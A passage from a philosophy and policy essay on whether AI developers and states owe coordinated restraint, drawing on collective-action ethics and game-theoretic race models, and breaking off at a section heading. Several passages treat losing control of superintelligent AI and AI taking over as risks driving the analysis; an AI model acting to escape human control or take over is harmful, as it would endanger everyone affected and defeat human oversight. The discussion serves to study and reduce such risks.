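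Some philosophers think people have reasons to contribute that don't depend on affecting the result. For example, giving water might express solidarity with the thirsty men. Nefsky replies that a person could express solidarity just as well by keeping the water and holding up a banner. To explain why people should give their water, we have to show what it does for the men.

Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the standards Nefsky sets for others, one of which is that a minor convenience should not outweigh the reason to act. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg object in *Reasons for action: making a difference to the security of outcomes* (2022) that the account finds reasons where there are none. In their example, you and Sally are on opposite sides of a wall in a game show. You each win a million dollars if you both raise your hands or both keep them down, and you both raise them.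 On Nefsky's account you also had a reason to keep your hand down, because that could have helped if Sally had kept hers down, even though it would in fact have lost both of you the money.

Gunnemyr's own account, in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), starts from causation. Gunnemyr points out that "it makes no difference" can mean that the act has no effect at all on the outcome, which is false if the act brings the outcome closer to happening. It can also mean that the outcome will happen either way, which may be true, but the act can still be one of its causes. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that you have a reason to do something when it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure.

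In an example from Gunnemyr and Touborg, you, Vanessa and Walter each have a boat on a lake. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a cheap toxic paint, and all three of you do. If you alone had used the safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but it would have been one switch from survival rather than two. Gunnemyr and Touborg think this gave each of you a reason to use the safe paint.

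They support this verdict with a version of the principle of moral harmony, which says that if a group gets a worse result than it could have had, at least one member must have failed to do what they had reason to do. The three boat owners are in the same position, so if one had such a reason, they all did. But they leave open how strong that reason is, which matters a great deal when acting alone does harm. If neither Whiff nor Poof is pushing, then on this account Whiff has a reason to push, because pushing would bring the result worth 10 one step closer. Whiff also has a reason not to push, because pushing alone would reduce the value of the result from 6 to 0. Someone who cares about results may also wonder what good it does to bring the lake closer to surviving if it dies anyway, unless the others might still have changed their minds.

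### Why a few large firms are different

In Parfit's desert case and Kagan's supermarket case, each person contributes very little and doesn't know what thousands of others will do. The Principle of Divisibility, Nefsky's account of helping and Gunnemyr's account of security are all meant to explain why each person should still contribute. These theories are hardly needed for a handful of AI developers, because Kagan's appeal to expected value is usually enough to explain why each developer should contribute.

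Suppose that five developers will prevent some harm if at least four of them hold back. One developer makes the difference only if exactly three of the other four hold back. If each of those four has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the rest, this will happen 25 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it will happen about 41 per cent of the time. Rivals watch one another, so their choices won't be fully independent, but the chance of making the difference is still far higher than the chance that one vote decides a national election. One developer's choice can also matter when it doesn't determine whether a threshold is met, because a single dangerous model may do serious harm on its own.

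A developer may underrate how much its own actions matter because of what Glover called a size illusion. A donor to famine relief can correctly say that the gift won't end the famine, but wrongly infer that it won't do anybody much good. Similarly, one company's longer safety tests won't make the whole industry safe, but they might stop that company's model from helping someone build a weapon.

Kagan's exception matters much more for a few firms than for many shoppers. No shopper will learn how many others are going to buy a chicken, but a developer may know that two of its rivals are going ahead. If four of the five developers must hold back, it knows that its own restraint can't bring the number to four. Expected value then gives it no reason to hold back unless its restraint would do some good by itself or might change a rival's mind.

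### When the others will not do their part

Must I do my part in the best joint plan if I know that the others won't do theirs? Philosophers first argued about a similar question involving one person at different times. In a 1986 article, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. It would be best if he agreed to write the review and then wrote it. But if he agrees, he will never write it, although nothing will prevent him from doing so. If he declines, somebody else will write a decent review.

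Possibilists think Procrastinate should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing Procrastinate can do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think Procrastinate should decline, because agreeing would in fact lead to a worse result. Possibilists object that this excuses people from a duty because of their own bad habits. But Jackson and Pargetter also think Procrastinate ought to agree *and* write the review, so on their view Procrastinate still does something wrong by doing neither.

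A company can be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose its board expects that if it promises to pause next year, it will give in to investors and break the promise after rivals have relied on it. A possibilist would tell the board to make the promise and keep it, while an actualist would tell it not to make a promise it is going to break. The actualist could add that the board should make the promise harder to break, for instance by giving an outside trustee the power to enforce it.

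Possibilism is much less plausible as a guide to acting with other people. Possibilists think Procrastinate should agree to write the review because Procrastinate can write it. But Whiff can't push Poof's button, so even a possibilist can advise Whiff not to push if Poof won't. A duty to restrain oneself that is grounded in outcomes can therefore lapse when others are certain not to cooperate and restraint alone would do no good.

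Frank Hindriks thinks that a person has to contribute only if the chance of success is high enough. If all three boat owners are set on using the toxic paint, his view implies that none of them has to buy the safe one. Gunnemyr and Touborg object that the ecosystem would then collapse even though nobody had failed to do what they had reason to do. In *Securing obligations* (2024), they add that Hindriks's view is wrong in some cases where the chance of success is low. Hindriks objects in turn that their account is wrong when the others are firmly unwilling. On outcome grounds, Hindriks seems right that nobody has to pay more for paint that can't save the lake.

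*When to Start Saving the Planet?* (Hindriks 2023) argues that when too few people are willing to cooperate, someone may still have to persuade others to join in, because this improves the prospect of success. That prospect can also become good enough well before enough people are willing. So a developer can't always wait for all its rivals to sign up, since its own decision to hold back might persuade the last of them.

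Robert Goodin asked in 2012 whether other people's unwillingness excuses anyone. Suppose neither of two bystanders is willing to help lift a beam off somebody. Each can truthfully say that the other wouldn't have helped. If that excuses one, it excuses both, and the victim dies without anyone having done wrong. Goodin answers that a bystander who would have refused anyway can't use the other's refusal as an excuse, which is similar to Aas's demand for readiness. This also answers Gunnemyr and Touborg's worry about the lake. If each of the three owners would have used the toxic paint whatever the others did, all three are at fault, even though none could have saved the lake alone.

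### Taking up other people's share

Sometimes those who are willing to help can do more to make up for those who are not. Suppose two swimmers are drowning and two bystanders could easily save one each, but one bystander leaves. If the remaining bystander could easily save both swimmers, must they do so?

Liam Murphy thinks that each of us has to do only our fair share, meaning what we would have to do if everybody did theirs. This implies that, in the case of the two swimmers, the remaining bystander may stop after saving one. Murphy's reason is that we shouldn't have to bear extra burdens because other people have failed in their duties. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) replies that the second swimmer shouldn't have to die because of the other bystander's failure either, and that dying is far worse than a second swim. Garrett Cullity adds that the reason to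 save the second swimmer is the same as if only one person had ever been in the water, namely that the swimmer badly needs help and the bystander can easily give it.

Murphy may still be right about the unfairness. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* defends a middle position, on which we must take up the slack but the people who left it to us have treated us unfairly. They wrong both the people they fail to help and those who have to do more as a result. The second wrong is the "burden dumping" of the title. On this view, the remaining bystander must save both swimmers but may justifiably be furious with the one who left.

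Developers can take on a rival's share of some burdens but not others. If five of them agree to fund an inspectorate equally and one refuses to pay, the other four can keep it running by paying a quarter more each. They should usually do so if the inspectorate prevents serious harm, but they should also try to recover the money, since a developer that refuses without penalty may well do it again. If one developer instead trains a dangerous model, the other four can't make up for it by delaying their own models for longer, because the delay doesn't make that model any less dangerous.

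### How likely must the others be to join in?

A developer will seldom be certain what its rivals are going to do. The assurance game shows how confident it needs to be before holding back becomes the better choice. Suppose that a careful developer is considering a six-month pause and cares only about reducing the chance of a catastrophe. The figures here are invented:

| Chance of catastrophe | Rivals hold back | Rivals go ahead |
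|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 2% | 10% |
| **Developer goes ahead** | 5% | 8% |

The risk is lowest if every developer holds back and highest if only the careful one does, because its less careful rivals then take the lead. So the careful developer should hold back if its rivals will, and otherwise go ahead.

Suppose that by holding back instead of going ahead, the developer gains G if its rivals also hold back and loses L if they don't. Let q be the chance that they hold back, and assume for now that the developer's choice won't affect theirs.

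1. Holding back gains G with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q.
2. So on average holding back is better than going ahead by qG − (1 − q)L.
3. This is more than zero when q(G + L) is greater than L.
4. So the developer should hold back only if q is greater than L/(G + L).

In the table, G is 3 percentage points and L is 2, so the threshold is 2/5, or 40 per cent. In the stag hunt, G is 1 and L is 3, so the same formula gives three in four. If holding back alone would do some good, L is negative and the developer should hold back whatever its rivals do. Working out which kind of figures AI developers face requires models of the race between them.

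The 40 per cent threshold is more demanding than it sounds, because it applies to the chance that *all* the necessary rivals hold back. If there are four of them and each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 41 per cent, just above the threshold.

Suppose the chance is only 25 per cent. The risk is then 8 per cent if the developer holds back and 7.25 per cent if it goes ahead, so it should go ahead. But it could still have a duty to raise that chance. Suppose it could raise the chance to 60 per cent by publishing definite terms and opening its computing facilities to inspectors. Holding back would then reduce the risk to 5.2 per cent, about two points lower than the best it could do before. Only a large loss from letting the inspectors in would outweigh that benefit. A developer can therefore owe its rivals a signal or an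 inspection even when it doesn't yet owe them restraint.

Inspection can help even if it doesn't change any rival's mind. If inspectors could tell the developer in advance what its rivals would do, the developer could hold back only when the rivals did. With the chance still at 25 per cent, this would reduce the risk from 7.25 to 6.5 per cent. Or the inspectors might discover within a few weeks that the rivals had gone ahead, so that the developer could restart before falling far behind. If the risk in that case were 8.5 per cent instead of 10, L would fall to half a point and the threshold to about 14 per cent. The 25 per cent chance would then exceed the threshold, so the developer should hold back at once.

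### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

The replaceability claim, that another developer will build the same thing anyway, resembles an argument Glover discussed about a scientist who is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory and knows that somebody else will take it if they turn it down. Glover accepted that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference to the outcome, but he thought people often overlook the other effects of what they do.

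Developers can make a stronger claim, which is that a careful company makes things worse by stopping because it leaves the lead to careless ones. William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and treats this as the defining argument of a race. According to Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, a developer is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for everyone else, on the grounds that this makes it more likely to win and that the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does. We can set the argument out like this:

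1. If we stop, our rivals will reach the same point about as soon.
2. They won't slow down because we have stopped.
3. We can do more for good laws as a leading developer than we could by stopping.
4. Our rivals are less careful than we are, so more harm will follow if they lead.
5. We should do whatever has the best results, given what the others will do.
6. So we should carry on.

The first four steps are factual, and a developer should have evidence for them. Saunders warns companies not to "race your own shadow" by assuming that a race is close without checking. A rival just behind the leader may be there because it has copied the leader's methods, in which case it will slow down once there is nothing new to copy. This can change the answer. If the risk in the table were 7 per cent, not 10, when only the careful developer held back, stopping would be better than going ahead even if every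 rival carried on.

Rivals' reactions are harder to predict. They might speed up because the lead is now within reach, or relax because they no longer fear losing. Glover observed that some small acts set off spirals, as when a political party loses votes because people think it can't win, and then looks even less likely to win. A developer that cuts its safety tests could start a spiral by persuading its rivals that they have to cut theirs, and one that lengthens its tests might start a spiral towards longer testing.

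It is also uncertain whether carrying on gives a company more influence on the law. Legislators may listen more closely to a company that is building the most capable models, but they might take more notice of one that stopped and explained why. A company that cites its influence on the law as a reason to carry on should at least be able to say which laws it has supported.

Developers may also misjudge which of them are careless. If each of five developers believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article in Time, compares developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks another, Bob, might sprint, bets that they can sprint more carefully than Bob, and sets off.

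Even a developer that is more careful than its rivals has to be careful enough to offset the danger it adds by racing. Saunders thinks some Western companies would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but that nobody knows how large the difference is or whether it will last. On competition with China, Saunders fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but is more afraid of both sides speeding up and cutting corners.

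The fifth step is the moral one. Some people would reject it because they think a company shouldn't take part in something wrong even if others will do it anyway. That objection is about complicity and doesn't rest on outcomes. Anyone who grounds duties in outcomes has to accept much of the fifth step, since the same reasoning implies that Whiff shouldn't push if Poof won't. But a developer that relies on this step usually treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed and considers only two options, stopping alone and carrying on. It could also carry on while offering to stop if the others do. Even if all four factual steps are true, they give it no reason not to make that offer. As Saunders points out, negotiating takes few resources compared with racing, and a developer that never tries to negotiate guarantees that negotiation won't succeed.

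Saunders also thinks that anyone in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and plan how they would do it. For example, a developer might stop once its lead was large enough to slow down safely, or once its closest rival had become equally careful. Its staff could then work on making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

If a developer has good evidence for the factual steps and its rivals have turned down a definite and reasonable offer, it may go ahead without breaching an outcome-grounded duty to hold back. But it should leave the offer open. Its rivals may have refused because each expected the others to refuse, and that expectation could change after an accident, a new law or the first signature.

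## What kind of strategic problem do AI developers face?

The careful developer that needed 40 per cent confidence in its rivals was in an assurance game only because of the figures invented for the example. With other figures, it might have been in a prisoner's dilemma or a hi-lo case, where its duty would have been different. Developers in a hi-lo case owe one another a clear proposal. In an assurance game they also owe evidence that they will keep to it, and in a prisoner's dilemma they owe help building a way to penalise cheats.

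Most people who model the AI race measure how well each party does by its own standards. Their models help show what it would take to get companies or states to hold back, but a duty grounded in outcomes also depends on the results for everyone else.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so lowering safety does a lot to help a team win.

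A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε:

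1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ.
3. It had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This loses it ε/n.
4. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

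| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make things worse, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by cutting corners. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. For example, if μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

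In the model, information about who is ahead also makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind can't be careful without risking its lead. Inspectors could examine developers' records without adding to this danger. Developers who want to hold back together need to know whether the others are keeping their word, and an inspector could report that without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

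Enmity matters most for a duty grounded in outcomes. If e is 0, the gain in step 2 is zero, so when capabilities are unknown, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. Teams that cared only whether somebody's AI worked would have no reason to cut safety to beat an equally careful rival.

Impartial developers, who care only that the winning AI works, might still have a reason to beat a careless rival. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1 and capabilities are unknown. One team has fixed its safety at 0.2, and the other is impartial. If the impartial team takes full precautions, it will almost certainly lose, and the winning AI will work about 22 per cent of the time. Its best choice is to lower its safety to about 0.53, which raises that figure to 27 per cent. But if both teams are impartial, each does best by being a third of a point safer than the other, so both raise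 their safety until it reaches 1. Impartial concern therefore prevents the race only if both teams share it, and a team that wrongly believes its rival is careless will cut its own safety unnecessarily.

### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Customers, courts and regulators can make carelessness expensive for a company in ways that Armstrong's model leaves out. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain by reaching the market early. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for much of the harm their products do. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it,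 and a catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for.

Suppose that a company gets *a* if it and its rival both develop AI responsibly, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will act responsibly, it does better by doing so too when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues read five factors off this inequality, each of which favours cooperation:

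- **High trust:** the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate (*p* is higher).
- **Shared upside:** both gain more when both cooperate (*a* is higher).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses less (*b* is higher).
- **Low advantage:** a company that exploits a cooperative rival gains less (*c* is lower).
- **Shared downside:** both do worse when neither cooperates (*d* is lower).

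We can see how the factors combine by starting from Bykvist and Klint Jensen's prisoner's dilemma, in which *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 5 and *d* is 3, and adding one invented change at a time:

| Change | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| None | No level is enough |
| Fines reduce *c* from 5 to 3.5 | 86% |
| Customers reward the safer company, raising *b* from 0 to 2 | 67% |
| Liability for accidents reduces *d* from 3 to 2.5 | 50% |
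| Shared safety research raises *a* from 4 to 4.5 | 33% |

The fines turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by removing a company's gain from exploiting a cooperative rival. The changes to *b* and *d* could not have done this, because a company protected from exploitation can still gain by exploiting others. Once the fines have removed that gain, each later change reduces how confident a company must be that its rival will cooperate before it does so too.

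Askell and colleagues say that trust and incentives also reinforce each other. If one company shows more trust in another, the other has reason to return it, and a visible loss of trust can spread in the same way. They expect cooperation to be harder in a close contest, because a small advantage then matters more. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over customers, staff and research.

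### What happens when developers copy success

Evolutionary models don't assume that anyone works out an equilibrium. They imagine a population of developers that copy whatever has been paying best, and ask which policy takes over. In a 2020 model by The Anh Han and colleagues, unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but may lose everything in an accident. Suppose they move 1.5 times as fast and have a probability r of losing everything. If the prize is large and close, so that running costs hardly matter, a developer's average payoff over time is roughly proportional to these amounts:

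| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.5(1 − r) | 0.75(1 − r) |

When r is above 33 per cent, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But if half of them start out safe and half unsafe, the safe policy spreads only when r is above 78 per cent. Between those values, developers copy one another and end up with a result that is worse for all of them. From 33 to 67 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 per cent, they are in an assurance game, and the safe policy fails to spread because too few of them started out safe.

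In this version, an accident hurts only the developer that caused it, so the 33 per cent figure excludes harm to the public. If we include that harm, universal safety could be the better result even if the risk were much lower. But developers would have no more reason to choose it, so copying would lead to a bad result over an even wider range of risks.

### Reasons to doubt that racing is a prisoner's dilemma

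Discussions of a race between states usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match capable people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Those who favour racing expect the first state to build such AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others. A state would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would be that powerful, racing towards it could also provoke a war between great powers, lead to a loss of control over the AI, and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states which put survival first are in a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

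Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | One holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Add the risk of catastrophe** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Doubt the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
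| **Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They doubt that a state would gain a decisive advantage, because it might need a long lead to dominate others, and rivals could shorten that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centres. In the last row, each state does best by holding back if the other does too. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, but if we took the numbers literally, a state would need to be more than one-third confident that the other would hold back for holding back to be its best choice.

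In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better reply to restraint only in the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because states would check and enforce agreements. A sceptic can fairly object that this assumes much of the cooperation that is in doubt. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make racing look too good in the second row, where they add the risk of catastrophe only when both states race, because a state that raced alone could also lose control of its AI.

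*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, includes the risk of losing control of the AI in its payoffs. The post sets the payoff at zero if neither side builds superintelligence. Let W be how good it is to win with an AI that stays under control, D how bad it is if the AI escapes control, and q the chance that it escapes. The expected payoff for a side that builds alone is (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the two sides are in an assurance game. The threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

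The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI development. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it and using it are the same act. If a rival builds superintelligence in secret and keeps control of it, others have no chance to retaliate. The post answers that the formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so the fear of losing can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

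That is correct, but the fear of losing affects how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose q is 20 per cent and D is nine times W. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. Ash's worry is therefore a good argument for inspection, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible.

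### When a moratorium suits both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Dung is also an author, so the paper is not wholly independent support. Two other authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until it can be built safely.

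Each state chooses to race or to pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner takes all, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing safely. The model also includes the size of one state's lead and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take.

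The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states choose the same policy.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | Both race |
| **2** | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Leader pauses, laggard races |
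| **5** | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Both pause |
| **10** | Both pause, even without trust | Both pause |

A moratorium can therefore fail in more than one way. Evenly matched states both race if they don't fear catastrophe enough, because racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If one state is well ahead, it may be willing to pause while the laggard sees that pause as its only opportunity. At a cost of 2, the laggard in the table races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Trust can't solve it, since the laggard races precisely when it expects the leader to pause. The leader would have to offer the laggard something, such as a share of the benefits, or make racing more costly.

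A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage or if states are less sure what it would take to win. If that uncertainty doubles, evenly matched states can agree to pause once C exceeds about 0.8, instead of 1.6.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. A state that pauses in the model can still go on to win, and its superintelligence is then completely safe, so "pausing" means building more slowly without any risk. The two states choose once, nobody else can enter, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Each state also acts as a single agent, although a government facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the next twenty. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 as evidence that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. These suggest growing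 concern, but they don't show whether any government puts C above 1.6. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

### The best case for a true dilemma

The clearest case on the other side is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In its model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of succeeding first, where x is less than one half.

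Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. If the shared loss is below 24, each country will accelerate regardless of what the other does. If the loss is above 24, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because the loss will happen anyway and its own caution would only make it more likely to come second.

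This is a strong case for a dilemma if governments believe that the prize is enormous, that speed greatly improves their chance of winning it, and that the extra danger is modest. They could easily believe all three. But the condition is similar to the blog post's. In both models, the dilemma ends when a party's gain from racing alone is smaller than its expected loss from the danger it creates. The models differ more in the size of these amounts than in the structure of the race.

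Caution can be stable when countries choose repeatedly, even if a single choice would be a dilemma. Suppose the shared loss is 10, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Two countries that each commit to one policy will keep to the cautious baseline if it earns them at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating would until AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent per round, the baseline has to earn at least 14 more. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. A threat to accelerate in response to cheating can also keep both countries cautious, provided they would notice the cheating and enough time remains for the punishment to matter. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

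Companies probably benefit from racing in the meantime, because a better model brings in customers this year. They are also more likely than states to be in a dilemma because they have less to lose. A company can lose no more than it owns, while a state that lost control of a superintelligence might lose its whole population. Under the blog post's formula, a self-interested company is in a dilemma until the chance of disaster reaches 50 per cent, assuming its own ruin would be only as bad for it as winning would be good. But its directors and staff may care about much more than what the company stands to win or lose.

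The dilemma in RAND's model disappears if each country weighs both countries' payoffs equally. Who gets to AGI first then no longer matters, because one country's gain of 80 is the other's loss. Acceleration by either country only makes the pair worse off, by 2c. Both countries would therefore keep to the baseline without a treaty.

In this model, one reckless country creates as much danger as two, so if one country accelerates anyway, the other's caution changes nothing. This is the no-difference problem again. Abraham and colleagues recognise that two might be more dangerous than one, in which case restraint by one country does some good by itself. But if the cautious country would have built a safer AI, its restraint could do harm. In most of these models, whether one party's restraint helps or harms when nobody joins in is an assumption rather than a result.

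### Playing out the race

Role-playing games can show how people negotiate, bluff or panic, which a payoff table can't. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, participants act as the leaders of governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. In these games, AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Weak cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

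The games show that rivals can work out an agreement themselves, and that reaching an agreement is easier than keeping it. They are weak evidence about how often real leaders would succeed, because the organisers set the rules, including how dangerous AI would be, and the players had no shareholders or voters to answer to.

### Grace's four leaders

Only a few people might need to reach a real agreement, and some of them already say that AI could be catastrophic. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. An ordinary person can't do much about an arms race, but these four are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting things done. Grace asks whether, if they talked and all wanted to pause, they would really be unable to persuade the other people they needed or find a way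 to check on one another. They would also need the agreement of China's leader, and Grace asks what exactly makes that difficult. He may refuse to talk to them, or they may have nothing he wants, but someone should find out before assuming so.

Grace is right that calling the situation an arms race doesn't explain why these particular developers can't agree. Each may be wrong about what the others want, like the riders who each thought the others wanted to leave Jane behind, and they could find out by talking.

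The problem may be harder than Grace suggests, partly because leaders who all admit the danger may still disagree about its size. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent still does better, by their own standards, by racing even when the others have stopped.

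The companies' leaders also can't act freely. A chief executive who depends on investors may lose the job after announcing a pause, and a founder with voting control still needs money to pay for computing power. Competition law, which exists to stop companies colluding against their customers, could make their lawyers wary of even a first meeting. The four companies might also lose their lead to developers outside the agreement who carried on.

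Governments could remove some of these obstacles by permitting an agreement or by imposing the same limits on every company, but governments are rivals too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this may press its companies to go faster, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A law that ended the race between American companies would also do little to reassure the US government about China.

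Rendall and colleagues argue, however, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could start the race it fears by acting as though the race had already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no real rival is certain to. The four leaders are in a good position to test whether China would race regardless. They could agree among themselves on terms for a pause, including what China would have to do, and ask both governments to respond.

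## Would coordinated restraint lead to better outcomes?

Suppose the four leaders agreed on terms and both governments accepted them. The agreement would do good only if it led to better results than everyone carrying on, so an outcome-grounded duty to hold back depends on whether it would. People who want to "slow down AI" have very different kinds of restraint in mind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. *Coordinated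 Pausing* considers how developers could stop together when one of them discovers a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than these proposals, arguing for a worldwide halt and warning that even five years might not be enough.

Larsen and Dean (2026) are more definite in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a developer uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable. They would cap that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 and have an independent auditor check it. They roughly estimate that, with the cap, AI systems would start rapidly building ever better successors a year later.

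The premise to assess is that everyone would probably be better off if all the leading developers accepted such a cap for about a year, under audit, than if they all continued at full speed. This premise doesn't cover a developer that stops alone, and it could be true of a one-year slowdown but false of a twenty-year ban. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year most likely won't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so much of the slowdown's value depends on whether governments use the time to set up something more durable.

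### What a year could buy

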